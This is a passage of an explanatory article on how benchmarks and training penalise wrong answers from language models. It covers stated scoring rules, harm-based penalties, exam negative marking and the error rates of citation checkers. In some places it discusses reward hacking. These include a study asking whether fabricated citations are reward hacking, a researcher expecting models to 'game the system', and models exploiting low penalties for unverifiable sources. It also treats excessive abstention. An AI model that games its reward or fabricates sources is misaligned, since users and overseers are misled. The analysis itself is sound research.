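Researchers had already built special hallucination tests that penalize errors, but OpenAI argues in a preprint that adding more won't help much. The preprint compares guessing with a model's habit of starting too many responses with "Certainly". One test is enough to discourage that habit, because dropping the word barely affects the model's other scores. But a model that stops guessing scores lower on almost every major benchmark, so a developer whose model does well on one hallucination test loses points on many other tests.

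Kalai and colleagues propose changing the main benchmarks to state the scoring rule in each question, which they call an open rubric. For a penalty of L = 1, the question would add that a correct answer earns 1 point and an incorrect one loses 1, so the model should abstain if it is less than 50% likely to be right. For L = 0, it would tell the model to make its best guess. The preprint misprinted the penalty for a 75% threshold as 2, and the *Nature* version corrects it to 3.

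If a question states the penalty for a wrong answer, the best policy at any penalty is to answer only when confidence exceeds the threshold that penalty implies. If the penalty is hidden, a model that answers readily scores better when the penalty is low, and one that abstains more often scores better when it is high, so no single model is best at every penalty unless it is always right. Developers wouldn't have to agree on the right penalty, since a benchmark could state several, even arbitrary ones. Human exams such as India's JEE, NEET and GATE and earlier versions of the American SAT have likewise penalized wrong answers or given partial credit for blanks, and stated the rule in their instructions.

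GPT-5-mini's result shows why this might appeal to developers. Once the question included an instruction to guess, the model's tendency to abstain no longer kept it from leading in accuracy. A developer could train a model to abstain without lowering its headline score, as long as the model still guesses on request. However, an open rubric at L = 0 only removes the disadvantage of abstaining. A leaderboard that published only that score would still give developers no reason to make a model abstain.

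Kalai and colleagues concede that users rarely state a confidence threshold. An open rubric measures whether a model adjusts to a stated penalty, but in an ordinary chat the model has to infer how serious an error would be. Inventing the meaning of an acronym may do little harm, while overstating the capacity of a lift could be dangerous. A test with hidden penalties suited to each question could measure that judgement, but somebody would have to decide how harmful each error is. Developers setting a training penalty therefore can't assume that a model that does well with a stated penalty will also do well without one.

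### Other explanations for guessing

Reward models, like benchmarks, can reward a confident guess, and better benchmarks would not remove that incentive. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists reward models alongside benchmarks and leaderboards. Better evidence comes from the experiment by Wen and colleagues described earlier, in which training on imitated human approval made wrong answers more convincing.

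Fabricated citations are another way to test whether rewards are responsible. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, put 900 questions about law, science and medicine to twelve versions of openly available models, some pretrained only and others post-trained. The fabrication rate was 4.8% before post-training and 56.7% after. Asking for citations raised the rate sharply in the post-trained models but not in the pretrained ones, and the two effects differed by 47.8 percentage points. Asking for a longer answer did not account for the effect, since asking for citations raised fabrication by 28.4 points more than a length-matched prompt did, or by 12.6 points more in Naboulsi's preregistered analysis.

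A more specific prediction failed. Some questions had a real but obscure source, and others had no correct source. A model is unlikely to cite a correct source in either case, but the honest response is different. Naboulsi reasoned that a model that simply lacks knowledge should behave similarly on both kinds of question, while one that has learned to fabricate for reward should not. Post-training was expected to increase fabrication most where the incentive to fabricate was greatest. It did not, even after three more model versions gave the test more statistical power.

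Naboulsi concludes that reward hacking, in which a model scores well on a stand-in for the real goal at the goal's expense, is possible but not proven. Models may also invent citations because post-training teaches them to follow instructions, including requests for sources. An experiment would have to change the reward during training to separate these causes.

The study suggests a source of reward other than accuracy tests. Naboulsi trained a simple preference model on surface features of citations, with no information about whether the cited works existed. It preferred the post-trained output 86% of the time, mainly because that output contained more citations. By contrast, nine of the ten benchmarks in the survey by Kalai and colleagues give no credit for citations. Accuracy scores alone are therefore unlikely to explain this habit, unless a general tendency to guess carries over to sources.

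Models can also guess because they misjudge what they know. Naru News' *If AI doesn't know, why won't it just say “I don't know”?* (2026) describes Anthropic's research into the internal workings of one of its models. A circuit for "I don't know" was on by default, and a signal for familiar names switched it off. Sometimes the signal was active for a name the model recognised but knew too little about, and the model then made something up. In such cases the model has misestimated p, and a better penalty would not directly correct that.

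Behaviour under explicit instructions supports the same conclusion. OpenAI's preprint reports that DeepSeek-V3 gave three different wrong dates in three attempts when asked for Kalai's birthday only if it knew it. The four models in the *Nature* experiment also guessed too often when the question stated a penalty of 3 or 9. If they had guessed only because they assumed errors carried no penalty, stating the penalty should have stopped them. These results don't rule out grading as an underlying cause, because the models may have been trained for so long without penalties that they never learned to judge their own confidence well. But they suggest that changing a test's instructions isn't enough without further training.

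### Would users accept more refusals?

Wei Xing, an AI researcher at the University of Sheffield, objects that the remedy would drive users away. In a 2025 article in The Conversation, quoted in Science Norway's *Why does AI keep making things up that aren't true?*, Xing estimated from the preprint's data that a model might answer "I don't know" to roughly a third of questions. Users accustomed to confident answers "would likely abandon such systems rapidly", he wrote. He also told the magazine *Science* that "Fixing hallucinations would kill the product", according to an extract posted to Slashdot by sciencehabit in *AI hallucinates because it's trained to fake answers it doesn't know*.

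Erik Velldal, a professor of informatics at the University of Oslo, partly disagrees. He told Science Norway that people want clear answers, but not wrong ones, and that he would rather a model admitted ignorance. He also warned that a model that refuses too often isn't useful.

The disagreement is partly about the size of the penalty. The proposal does not set a fixed refusal rate, which depends on L, the difficulty of the questions and what the model knows. GPT-5-mini abstained on well over half the SimpleQA questions, but guessing would have given users few additional correct answers. Xing's commercial worry is still plausible, because users rarely check citations and may not notice that a more confident competitor is often wrong. A company that sets the penalty by how long users stay could therefore choose a much lower one than a company that counts the harm from errors.

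Some commentators also have doubts about using this remedy in training. Hackaday's *Your LLM Won't Stop Lying Any Time Soon* (2025) warns that rewarding "I don't know" may eventually produce a model that gives no other response. Always abstaining wouldn't be the best policy for a model whose confidence in some answers is above the threshold, but training doesn't always find the best policy. Hao Peng of the University of Illinois, quoted by KRWG (2026), expects that even models trained to say "I don't know" may "game the system" for reward.

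### Answers that don't fit three categories

OpenAI's preprint calls the division into correct, incorrect and "I don't know" a "false trichotomy". These categories treat all errors alike, so a model that dated the Hector's arrival one day too late would lose as much as one that was wrong by decades. They also omit other ways of expressing uncertainty, such as leaving out a doubtful detail or asking the user a question. The preprint defends the three categories as a practical improvement on two because they at least include the option to abstain.

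The division works worst for long answers. Velldal doubts that the proposal would transfer easily to essays or research summaries, where a model makes many claims at once. The preprint suggests counting a response as an error if it contains any falsehood, though it adds that degrees of error would be more natural. Suppose a model writes a biography with 20 independent claims, each 95% likely to be true. The chance that all are true is only about 36%, so at L = 1 the model should decline to write the biography, even though on average 19 of the 20 claims would be correct.

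## Choosing the size of the penalty

The threshold formula converts a penalty into a required confidence, but a developer still has to choose the penalty. The developer can base it on the harm that wrong answers do, or follow convention, since many tests use a penalty of 1. A test can also state an arbitrary penalty in each question, or score a model at several penalties. Exam boards have debated the same choice for decades, and some of what they learned applies to models.

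### Estimating the harm

Count the benefit of a correct answer to the user as 1. Let h be the harm done by a wrong answer and c the cost to the user of getting no answer, both in the same units. Answering is then worth p − h(1 − p) on average, and abstaining is worth −c. Answering is the better choice when

p > (h − c)/(1 + h).

If a wrong answer does nine times as much harm as a correct one does good, and abstaining does no harm, the confidence threshold for answering is 90%. If abstaining instead does as much harm as a correct answer does good, the threshold falls to 80%.

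The usual score gives an abstention 0, so these values need converting before they can serve as a penalty. Adding c to all three makes an abstention worth 0, a correct answer 1 + c and a wrong answer −(h − c). Dividing by 1 + c then gives

L = (h − c)/(1 + c).

With h = 9, the cost of silence has a large effect on the penalty:

| Cost of silence (c) | Confidence threshold (t) | Penalty (L) |
|---|---|---|
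| 0 | 90% | 9 |
| 0.5 | 85% | 5.7 |
| 1 | 80% | 4 |
| 2 | 70% | 2.3 |
| 4 | 50% | 1 |
| 9 | 0% | 0 |

A developer who sets L = 9 because errors are nine times as bad as correct answers are good, but overlooks that abstaining is worth −1, will make the model abstain too often. It will decline every question on which its confidence is between 80% and 90%. At 85% confidence, an answer is worth 0.85 − (9 × 0.15) = −0.5 on average, which is better than the −1 for abstaining.

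The loss adds up over many questions. In the earlier example of 100 questions, with h = 9 and c = 2, a model that follows L = 9 gives 38 correct answers and 2 wrong ones and abstains 60 times, for a total value of 38 − 18 − 120 = −100. With the right penalty of 2.3, it gives 54 correct answers and 6 wrong ones and abstains 40 times, for a total of 54 − 54 − 80 = −80.

The harm done by abstaining depends on what else the user can do. A user with a search engine open loses a few seconds when a chatbot replies "I don't know", but a bank customer may have nowhere else to ask if the chatbot has replaced the telephone line. All three values also need to be measured from the same baseline. If a developer has measured the benefit of a correct answer and the harm of a wrong one relative to getting no answer, then c, the harm of abstaining, is already zero, and subtracting a separate estimate of it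 would make the threshold too low.

Harm is harder to estimate, partly because it depends on whether the user notices the mistake. Suppose a wrong answer does 10 units of harm if the user relies on it and 1 if the user catches it, and users catch one in ten. Then h is (0.9 × 10) + (0.1 × 1) = 9.1. A developer shouldn't assume that users catch most mistakes, since participants in Ding and colleagues' experiment checked only about a tenth of the answers that had citations. A correct answer with useless support does less harm, mainly by wasting the time of anyone who tries to check it. If one penalty covers both kinds of failure, h should be the average of the two harms, weighted by how often each failure occurs.

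Such estimates will be rough, but the threshold isn't very sensitive to h when h is large. If abstaining carries no penalty, halving h from 9 to 4.5 lowers the threshold from 90% to 82%, and doubling it to 18 raises the threshold to 95%. Differences between questions are a bigger problem. A penalty based on average harm would be too lenient for the lift capacity in the earlier example and too strict for the invented acronym, which is one reason to consider rewards that vary by question.

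### A ranking without sizes

Developers' published rules may rank the outcomes without specifying how much better one is than another. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company's models should behave, ranks a confident right answer first, followed by a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. Kalai and colleagues, citing a later version, shorten the ranking to correct answer, no answer and wrong answer, and call it "vague".

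Any positive penalty fits this ranking, which places "I don't know" between a correct answer and a wrong one. A penalty of 0.01 requires 1% confidence to answer, and a penalty of 99 requires 99%. In terms of harm, the ranking implies only that h is greater than c.

The document's examples also show when abstention is penalized. In one, a user sends a blurry photograph of a pill bottle and asks what the pill is for. OpenAI marks both "It looks like ibuprofen" and "I can't answer that" as violations. The approved reply explains that the label is unreadable and asks for the name of the medication. In another example, involving a hard competition math problem, "This question is too hard for me" is a violation, while a reply that describes two failed attempts and offers to continue has only "minor issues".

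OpenAI therefore treats abstaining as having a downside, and it prefers an abstention that helps the user or shows some effort to a bare refusal. A score that gives every abstention 0 ignores that difference. OpenAI also asks for more caution when an error could do serious harm, and tells the model to weigh the consequences of a wrong assumption against the inconvenience of asking the user. These instructions describe h and c in words, but a developer training on them still has to choose numerical values for both.

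### The conventional penalty of 1

Many test designers avoid the estimate by deducting one point for a wrong answer, which sets the threshold at 50%. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, did this for a test of 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics, made by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. Its main score, the Omniscience Index, is

100 × (correct answers − incorrect answers) / (all questions).

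The index runs from −100 to 100 and is positive only if a model gives more correct answers than incorrect ones. The grader can also mark an answer as partly correct, such as "25" when the reference answer is 24.8. Such an answer adds nothing, like an abstention, so a model can be less confident that its answer is fully correct and still expect to gain by answering. For example, an answer with a 40% chance of being correct, a 30% chance of being partly correct and a 30% chance of being wrong has a positive expected contribution, even though 40% is below the nominal threshold.

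Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that a model that abstained on every question would score 0, which would have placed it fourth among the 36 models they tested. Even the most cautious of those models attempted 42% of the questions.

Anthropic uses the public questions from the same test to calculate the net score mentioned earlier, which also has a penalty of 1, and reports the results in its system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models. The 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5.1 shows that a score based on a single penalty can hide differences between models. Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than its predecessor, Mythos 5, and gave more correct and more incorrect answers. Its net score was slightly lower, but the difference was within the margin of error. Mythos 5.1 would lead with no penalty but fall behind Mythos 5 at L = 3.

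The ranking of another pair of models depends on the weight given to errors. On its Transparency Hub, a website that summarises the system cards for general readers, Anthropic (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 5.5 gave more right answers than Sonnet 5 and slightly more wrong ones. Sonnet 5.5 scored better when the company weighed right answers against wrong ones, but the summary doesn't include the weight used, and a large enough penalty for wrong answers would reverse the result.

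SimpleQA, the set of short factual questions used in several earlier examples, has a different main score. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, combine accuracy over all questions with accuracy when answering by taking their harmonic mean, an average that stays low if either number is low. The result is an F-score,

F = 2C/(2C + 2W + N),

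where C is the number of correct answers, W the number of wrong ones and N the number of abstentions. Wei and colleagues credit Adam Kalai with noticing that this score rewards guessing. They prove that a model always gains by answering when it is more than 50% sure.

The actual threshold is lower than that. Answering a question adds 2 to the denominator, and 2 to the numerator if the answer is right, while abstaining adds 1 to the denominator. So on a long test, answering is better whenever p is greater than F/2. GPT-4o's F-score was 38.4%, so it would have gained by giving any answer more than about 19% likely to be correct. That threshold corresponds to a penalty of about 0.24. The threshold also rises as a model improves, so models with different scores have different incentives on the same test.

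Wei and colleagues suggest removing this loophole with a fixed penalty, which they admit would be "somewhat arbitrary". Their example is a penalty of 9, under which a model scores above zero only if at least 90% of its attempted answers are correct. None of the eight models they tested came close. Jackson and colleagues built on this suggestion but chose a penalty of 1.

L = 1 is useful mainly because readers can easily interpret the result and compare it across tests, but it isn't based on an estimate of harm. By the formula above, it is the right penalty when h = 1 + 2c, so when abstaining has no downside, a wrong answer must do exactly as much harm as a correct one does good. That may be reasonable for a quiz game, but in a pharmacy this penalty would mean giving out a dose that was 49% likely to be wrong. Kalai and colleagues make the same objection, though they consider a 50% threshold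 arguably better than the usual 0%.

### Stating one penalty, or scoring several

An open rubric states the penalty in the question, so even an arbitrary penalty defines the task without an estimate of harm. A stated penalty is enough for comparing models, but anyone who deploys a model still has to choose a threshold for users who don't state their own.

Reporting results at several penalties leaves that decision to the reader. If the test doesn't state the penalty, the model's answers are the same at every L, and each score is the number of correct answers minus L times the number of wrong ones. The results that Wei and colleagues published for four models of 2024 give these scores per hundred questions:

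| Model | Correct | Wrong | L = 0 | L = 1 | L = 3 | L = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 42.7 | 48.1 | 42.7 | −5.4 | −101.6 | −390.2 |
| GPT-4o | 38.2 | 60.8 | 38.2 | −22.6 | −144.2 | −509.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 28.9 | 36.1 | 28.9 | −7.2 | −79.4 | −296.0 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 5.1 | 19.6 | 5.1 | −14.5 | −53.7 | −171.3 |

Of the four models, o1-preview scores highest up to a penalty of about 1.15, then Claude 3.5 Sonnet up to about 1.44, and Claude 3 Haiku after that. Haiku gave the fewest correct answers, and only about a fifth of the answers it attempted were correct, but it leads at high penalties because it declined three-quarters of the questions. Once every model scores below zero, the ranking mostly reflects how often each one abstained. A plot of score against penalty should therefore include a horizontal line at zero to show the score of a model that never answers.

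Averaging the four scores into one number would bring back a single penalty. For a fixed set of answers, the plain average over L = 0, 1, 3 and 9 equals the score at their mean, L = 3.25, which implies a threshold of about 76%. If the developer first divides each score by 1 + L, so that large penalties don't dominate, the average ranks models in the same order as a penalty of about 1.16. Both averages are defensible, but in the table Haiku ranks first on the plain average, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranks first by a small margin on the scaled one.

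If the questions do state the penalty, a model can change its answers to suit it, so each value needs a separate run of the test. Kalai and colleagues ran it at L = 0, 1, 3 and 9 to evaluate the consistency check described earlier, in which a model answers twice and abstains if its answers disagree. At L = 0, the model instead chose the better of the two answers. The check improved all four models' scores at every penalty. When one method scores best at every plausible penalty, as it did here, a developer can adopt it without first choosing L.

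### Negative marking in exams

Exam boards have long deducted marks for wrong answers on multiple-choice tests, usually with a formula based on the number of options. With k options, a blind guess is right with probability 1/k and wrong with probability (k − 1)/k. Its expected score is zero when the penalty is

L = 1/(k − 1).

This formula deducts 1 point for true-or-false questions, a third of a point for questions with four options and a quarter of a point for those with five. The threshold is 1/k, the chance of guessing correctly among k options. The formula is meant to stop lucky guesses from inflating scores and does not account for the harm an error might cause. For a question with 365 possible dates, as in the earlier birthday example, the penalty would be only 1/364 of a point.

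A candidate who can rule out even one option gains by guessing. With four of five options left, the expected score is 0.25 − (0.75 × 0.25), or about 0.06 points. With three left, it is about 0.17. Budescu and Bar-Hillel (1993), in *To Guess or Not to Guess*, observe that test instructions typically discourage guessing even though a random guess and a blank have the same expected score under the formula. A candidate who follows those instructions can score lower than one who ignores them.

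People often pass up such points. The online essay *Shut Up And Guess* describes a student who refused on moral grounds to guess on a true-or-false test that deducted half a point for each error. Guessing on 30 questions would have gained him 7.5 points on average, with about a 2% chance of a net loss. On a later test with no deduction, the same student guessed freely. The essay attributes his earlier refusal to a fear of losing points.

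Katherine Baldiga's *Gender Differences in Willingness to Guess* (2014) provides stronger evidence. She gave participants practice questions from SAT subject tests, used for American college admissions, and varied whether wrong answers lost points. Everyone answered every question when there was no penalty, but when there was one, women skipped significantly more questions than men with similar knowledge and confidence. Among people with the same knowledge, those who skipped questions scored worse. Differences in attitudes to risk explained less than half of the gap between men and women, so something else also discouraged guessing.

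The wording of the scoring rule may matter too. *Prospect Theory Analysis of Guessing in Multiple Choice Tests* describes three experiments on how framing affects guessing. Participants said how certain they would need to be before answering questions on hypothetical tests. In prospect theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point and usually dislike a loss more than they like a gain of the same size. A deduction for errors could therefore discourage guessing more than an equivalent bonus for blanks.

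Researchers disagree about what penalty exam boards should set for wrong answers. Budescu and Bar-Hillel recommend counting only correct answers (L = 0). They argue that this discourages omissions and is less sensitive to candidates' motives, to their limited ability to judge uncertainty and to quirks in the questions. In *Optimal correction for guessing in multiple-choice tests* (2010), by contrast, Espinosa and Gardeazabal found that a relatively high penalty made scores reflect knowledge most accurately. They simulated candidates with different levels of knowledge and different attitudes to risk. The penalty put risk-averse candidates at a disadvantage, but this effect was small compared with the random error that guessing would have added.

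The College Board, which owns the SAT, chose L = 0 when it redesigned the test in 2016. The main test had previously deducted a quarter of a point for a wrong answer to a five-option question. The College Board wanted to encourage students to give their best answer to every question. Students no longer had to decide whether a guess was worthwhile, so their willingness to take risks had less influence on their scores.

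### Confidence-based marking

Instead of choosing one threshold, an exam can ask candidates how sure they are. Tony Gardner-Medwin of University College London developed a scheme in which students choose one of three certainty levels for each answer:

| Certainty | Mark if correct | Mark if wrong | Expected mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1 | 0 | p |
| Medium | 2 | −2 | 4p − 2 |
| High | 3 | −6 | 9p − 6 |

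Medium certainty is better than low when 4p − 2 > p, which means p > 2/3. High certainty is better than medium when 9p − 6 > 4p − 2, which means p > 4/5. A student who is 75% sure should therefore choose medium, which earns 1 mark on average, while low and high each earn 0.75.

The thresholds also follow from the change in marks between levels. Moving from low to medium adds 1 mark if the answer is correct and subtracts 2 if it is wrong, so it is a bet with L = 2. Moving from medium to high adds another mark or subtracts another 4, so L = 4. The low level has no penalty, so L = 0. In effect, each question tests the candidate at all three values of L at once, and the marks are the sum of the results.

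Students have no reason to leave a question blank, because a low-certainty answer can't lose marks. This would be a drawback for a chatbot, because even its least certain answers would reach users. Removing the low-certainty option solves this. Abstaining then scores 0, a medium-certainty answer scores 1 if right and −2 if wrong, and a high-certainty answer scores 2 if right and −6 if wrong. The confidence thresholds are still 2/3 and 4/5, but the model should now abstain below 2/3.

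Some decision analysis courses use a finer scale. *Scoring Rules and Decision Analysis Education* (Bickel, 2010) describes multiple-choice exams in which students assign a probability to every option. Like the strictly proper rules described earlier, the scoring rule is designed to reward students for giving their true beliefs.

### What carries over to models

The arithmetic of exam marking and the practice of announcing the rule in advance both apply to models unchanged. The main argument against deducting points for wrong answers is less relevant, because it depends on candidates who dislike losing points. Reinforcement learning raises a model's average reward, so it gives the model no direct reason to refuse a favourable bet just because it might lose. The framing of the rule may also matter less, since Kalai and colleagues got similar results from penalising errors and from giving credit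 for abstention.

Unlike cautious students, who answer too rarely, the tested models answered too often at stated penalties of 3 and 9. Dropping the penalty, as the College Board did, would encourage this.

Budescu and Bar-Hillel's concern about people's limited ability to judge uncertainty also applies to models, since many are overconfident. But a developer can try to improve a model's calibration through training, whereas an exam board has to accept candidates' judgement as it is.

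Exams also differ from chatbots in that nobody acts on a student's answers, so an exam board can choose whichever L measures knowledge best, including zero. A chatbot's users may act on what it tells them, for example by taking medicine or signing a contract, so its developer has to include the harm from wrong answers in the penalty, even if a lower penalty would better measure what the model knows.

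## Correcting the penalty for errors in the check

The threshold formula assumes a perfect check, but real checks make mistakes in both directions. A check might reject "15 September 1773" because the source writes the date in another format, or accept a wrong date because the quotation names the right ship. Call an answer good if it is correct and its support backs it up, and let p be the probability that the model's answer is good. The false rejection rate, a, is the share of good answers that fail the check. The false acceptance rate, b, is the share of bad answers that pass. (Papers on citation checkers often call a false rejection a "false positive", while papers on reinforcement learning use that term for a false acceptance.)

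A good answer passes with probability 1 − a and a bad one with probability b, so the model's overall chance of passing is

p(1 − a) + (1 − p)b = b + (1 − a − b)p.

The reward depends only on whether the answer passes, so answering pays when this chance exceeds t = L/(1 + L). If a + b is less than 1, that happens when

p > (t − b)/(1 − a − b).

With L = 9, a = 0.05 and b = 0.10, the real threshold is 0.80/0.85, or about 94%, instead of 90%. False rejections raise the threshold and false acceptances lower it. The net effect is a higher threshold whenever a × L is greater than b, so at high penalties even a few false rejections can outweigh a larger number of false acceptances.

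### When silence beats a correct answer

An answer that is certain to be good passes with probability 1 − a. If a is above 1 − t, that probability is below the threshold t, and the model does best by abstaining on every question, including those it is sure to answer correctly. At L = 9, a false rejection rate of 10% removes any gain from answering, because even an answer that is certain to be good earns an average of 0.9 points from passing and loses an average of 0.1 × 9 = 0.9 from being rejected. The limit is 25% at L = 3 and 1% at L = 99.

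False acceptances can cause the opposite problem. If b is above t, answering scores higher on average than abstaining, even when the answer is certain to be bad. With L = 1, this happens when the check passes more than half of bad answers.

A developer who knows both error rates can correct for them. To make the model answer only above an intended threshold p*, the developer works out how often an answer at that threshold would pass, and sets the penalty to match:

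t = p*(1 − a) + (1 − p*)b, and L = t/(1 − t).

Suppose the target confidence threshold p* is 0.8, and the check rejects 10% of correct answers (a = 0.10) and accepts 5% of wrong ones (b = 0.05). An answer with an 80% chance of being correct then passes the check with probability t = 0.73, so the corrected penalty L is about 2.7. The uncorrected penalty of 4 would have raised the actual threshold to 88%.

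The check's error rates are uncertain because they have to be estimated from a sample of answers that people have labelled. If the check rejects 10 of 100 good answers, the 95% confidence interval for a runs from about 6% to 17%, and the corrected penalty falls from about 3.2 to 2.1 across that range. Underestimating a is more harmful than overestimating it. If the developer sets L = 2.7, the real threshold is 76% when a is actually 5%, and 91% when it is 20%.

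### Error rates of real checkers

Many automatic checkers reject far more than 10% of good support. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (Goo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested five of them on 208 human-labelled pairs of scientific claims and passages. The first two columns of figures below come from its results, and the last two apply the formulas above.

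| Checker | False rejections (a) | False acceptances (b) | Penalty above which silence is always best | Corrected penalty for an 80% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttrScore-3B | 10% | 46% | 9 | 4.3 |
| OpenScholar's checker | 50% | 8% | 1 | 0.71 |
| GPT-4o | 54% | 8% | 0.85 | 0.62 |
| RAGAS | 70% | 4% | 0.43 | 0.33 |
| DeBERTa-NLI | 75% | 3% | 0.33 | 0.26 |

With four of these five checkers, a perfectly informed model would gain nothing by answering, even at the conventional penalty of 1. The checkers are strict partly because of their settings. Three of them produce a continuous score, and they separated good support from bad about equally well when Goo and colleagues compared them at the same catch rate. A developer can therefore lower the cutoff to reduce false rejections, but this increases false acceptances.

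A checker's strictness also affects audit results. Different checkers rated from about 3% to about 18% of the citations in the same AI-written answers as unsupported. When one checker flagged a citation, another rated it as supported 60 to 80% of the time.

Some newer checkers do better. *Beyond fabrication* (2026), a study of numbers in papers written by AI agents, gave a language model the same evidence as the human annotators, and the model accepted 97% of the claims that people could trace to their source. Requiring a strict rule-based checker to agree made acceptances more reliable (51 of 52 were correct), but the pair accepted only 54% of the traceable claims. Under a penalty, using the pair would make silence the best choice at any L above about 1.2. In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026), three judging models agreed with one annotator on 90 to 95% of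 claims, but GPT-5.2 flagged 12 claims that another annotator considered supported, apparently because it was stricter about overstatement.

Results vary even more when tools check whether a reference exists, although that task sounds easier. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tested thirteen tools on real and fabricated references, and the tools rejected between 4% and 70% of the real ones. The tool that rejected 4% simply looked up digital identifiers, and it missed 78% of the fabricated references. Claude Opus 4.7 had a better balance, rejecting 15% of real references and missing 9% of fabricated ones. Rewording the prompt changed a model's false rejection rate by 10 to 37 percentage points.

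Giving a model search tools didn't solve this. Models with access to bibliographic databases tended to reject a reference as soon as one database had no record of it, although each database is incomplete. Without tools, GPT-5.1 rejected 41% of real references in the main test and 76% of those from 2024 and 2025. A penalty based on such a check would teach a model to avoid citing new work.

### HalluHard

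*HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 950 opening questions about law, research, medicine and coding, each followed by two more questions in the same conversation. The models had to cite sources within the text, except on coding questions. A judging system extracted individual claims, searched the web and fetched the full text of sources, including PDFs. It then checked separately whether each reference was real and whether its content supported the claim.

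On the research questions, web search cut the share of claims with a bad reference from 38.6% to 7.0% for Claude Opus 4.5, but 29.5% of its claims still lacked support in the cited source. For GPT-5.2 with extended reasoning and web search, 6.4% of claims had a bad reference and 51.6% lacked support in the cited source.

Reading whole documents made the check more accurate. On more than 120 claims, the judge agreed with human annotators about content 87.9% of the time, compared with 81.8% for an older system that reads only search snippets. The two annotators agreed 92.5% of the time. A developer can't put these agreement rates straight into the correction because they don't give a and b separately. The remaining disputes were mostly about strictness, such as whether the source had to use the claim's exact wording. Some of these disputes come from an unclear standard, so a better judge would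 not resolve them.

### Separate penalties for different failures

Support can fail a check for different reasons. The source may contradict the claim, as when a page gives another date for the Hector's arrival. It may be real but fail to back the claim, because it describes another ship or supports only part of the sentence. Or the check may not find the source, because the model invented it, the search missed it, or the website blocked access.

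Fan and colleagues count a citation as a failure whether its source contradicts the claim, is irrelevant to it or only partly supports it. A reference that the judge cannot identify also fails, but a technical fault, such as a page that will not load, does not count against the model. Naboulsi, whose study of fabricated citations appeared earlier, used a separate "unverifiable" label. An initial search of five databases gave 35% of citations that label. The search's verdicts matched human labels on only 46% of a hand-checked sample, partly because it couldn't distinguish nonexistent works from works that the databases did not cover.

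These differences are a good reason to set separate penalties. A claim that its own source contradicts is likely to mislead the user, while a missing source may only waste time. The check's error rates also differ between types of failure, and a heavy penalty for missing sources would often fall on answers whose sources are good. With separate penalties, the model should answer when its chance of passing exceeds the sum of each failure's probability multiplied by its penalty. Suppose an answer has an 80% chance of passing, a 5% chance of contradiction (L = 9), a 5% chance of irrelevant support (L = 3) and a 10% chance that the check cannot find the source (L = 1). The expected penalty is 0.45 + 0.15 + 0.10 = 0.70, which is less than 0.80, so the model should answer. With a single penalty of 9, the expected penalty would be 1.8 and the model should abstain.

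The main objection is that a model can learn to fail in whichever way has the smallest penalty. If the penalty is 1 point for a missing source and 9 for a contradiction, a model with a doubtful claim risks less by citing an obscure book than by citing a web page that the check can read. At a penalty of 1, the model gains on average from citing the book if the check accepts more than half of the citations it cannot verify.

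Separate penalties also require the check to identify the kind of failure, which is harder than detecting an error. For *GANDR* (2026), a system for answering legal questions, two law-trained annotators sorted claims into four classes and agreed on 88.5% of them. *GANDR* notes that claims of absence, such as that no court has ruled on a question, are difficult because there may be no source to cite. In Naboulsi's data, the label for a real work that does not support the claim it is cited for was never used, so a penalty for it would have had no effect.

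The boundary between a real reference and a fabricated one is disputed. Naboulsi counted a real work with the wrong year as real, but a real title with another work's authors as fabricated. Fan and colleagues' judge rejected one reference because its page range ended at 644 instead of 645, though a human accepted it. When Kim and colleagues changed how they scored such inaccurate references, a different tool ranked first.

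On this evidence, it seems safer to start with the same penalty for contradicted and irrelevant support, and to treat sources that the check cannot open differently. Kim and colleagues recommend sending a reference to human review when only one database lacks it. In training, a developer can leave answers that cite inaccessible sources out of the update, but should watch whether the model starts citing such sources more often. If it does, those answers need a penalty too.

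### Spot checks

Thorough checks are expensive, so a developer may check only a random share of answers, r, and pay the rest as correct. If the check itself is perfect, a good answer always earns 1 point. A bad one earns 1 point with probability 1 − r and loses L with probability r. Setting the expected score to zero at p = t gives

L = (t + (1 − r)/r)/(1 − t).

For a 75% threshold, the penalty L is 3 when the developer checks every answer and 15 when they check one in four. The penalty rises fivefold rather than fourfold because bad answers that escape the check also earn a point. Spot checks in effect cause false acceptances at a rate of b = 1 − r, so the earlier correction gives the same result.

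Economists associate this trade-off between the probability and the severity of punishment with Gary Becker, who set out an economic approach to law enforcement in *Crime and Punishment* (Becker, 1974; first published in 1968). If a fine deters according to its expected cost, a government can save money by catching fewer offenders and fining each one more heavily. Taken to the extreme, the same reasoning would let a developer check one answer in a thousand and impose an enormous penalty.

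False rejections are one reason not to raise L. Each one costs a good answer the point it should have earned plus a penalty of L, for a total loss of 1 + L. If the developer checks every answer and the false rejection rate a is 10%, the average loss per good answer is 0.4 points at L = 3 and 1.6 points at L = 15, which is more than the answer was worth. Checking only one in four answers at L = 15 brings the average back to 0.4, but that average then comes from occasional losses of 16 points each.

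Such shocks matter in GRPO, the training method described earlier, because it compares responses within small groups. Suppose a group contains six good answers and two abstentions, and the check wrongly rejects one of the good answers. With L = 3, the group's average reward is 0.25, so the update discourages abstention. With L = 15, the average is −1.25, so the update encourages abstention even though all six answers were good.

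GRPO also weakens the deterrent effect of a rare, heavy penalty. It divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which keeps every advantage in a group of eight between about −2.65 and 2.65. In this example, raising L from 3 to 15 changes the failed answer's advantage only from −2.50 to −2.64. The spot-check formula balances expected scores, so it does not fully describe training that rescales each group's rewards.

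A simpler solution is usually to score unchecked answers 0 instead of 1. The expected score of answering is then r(p − L(1 − p)), which is positive under the same condition as with full checking, so the penalty can stay at 3, although the model learns from fewer answers. Leaving unchecked answers out of training works equally well. The larger penalty is necessary only when unchecked answers have to count as correct.

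### Reinforcement learning with a noisy check

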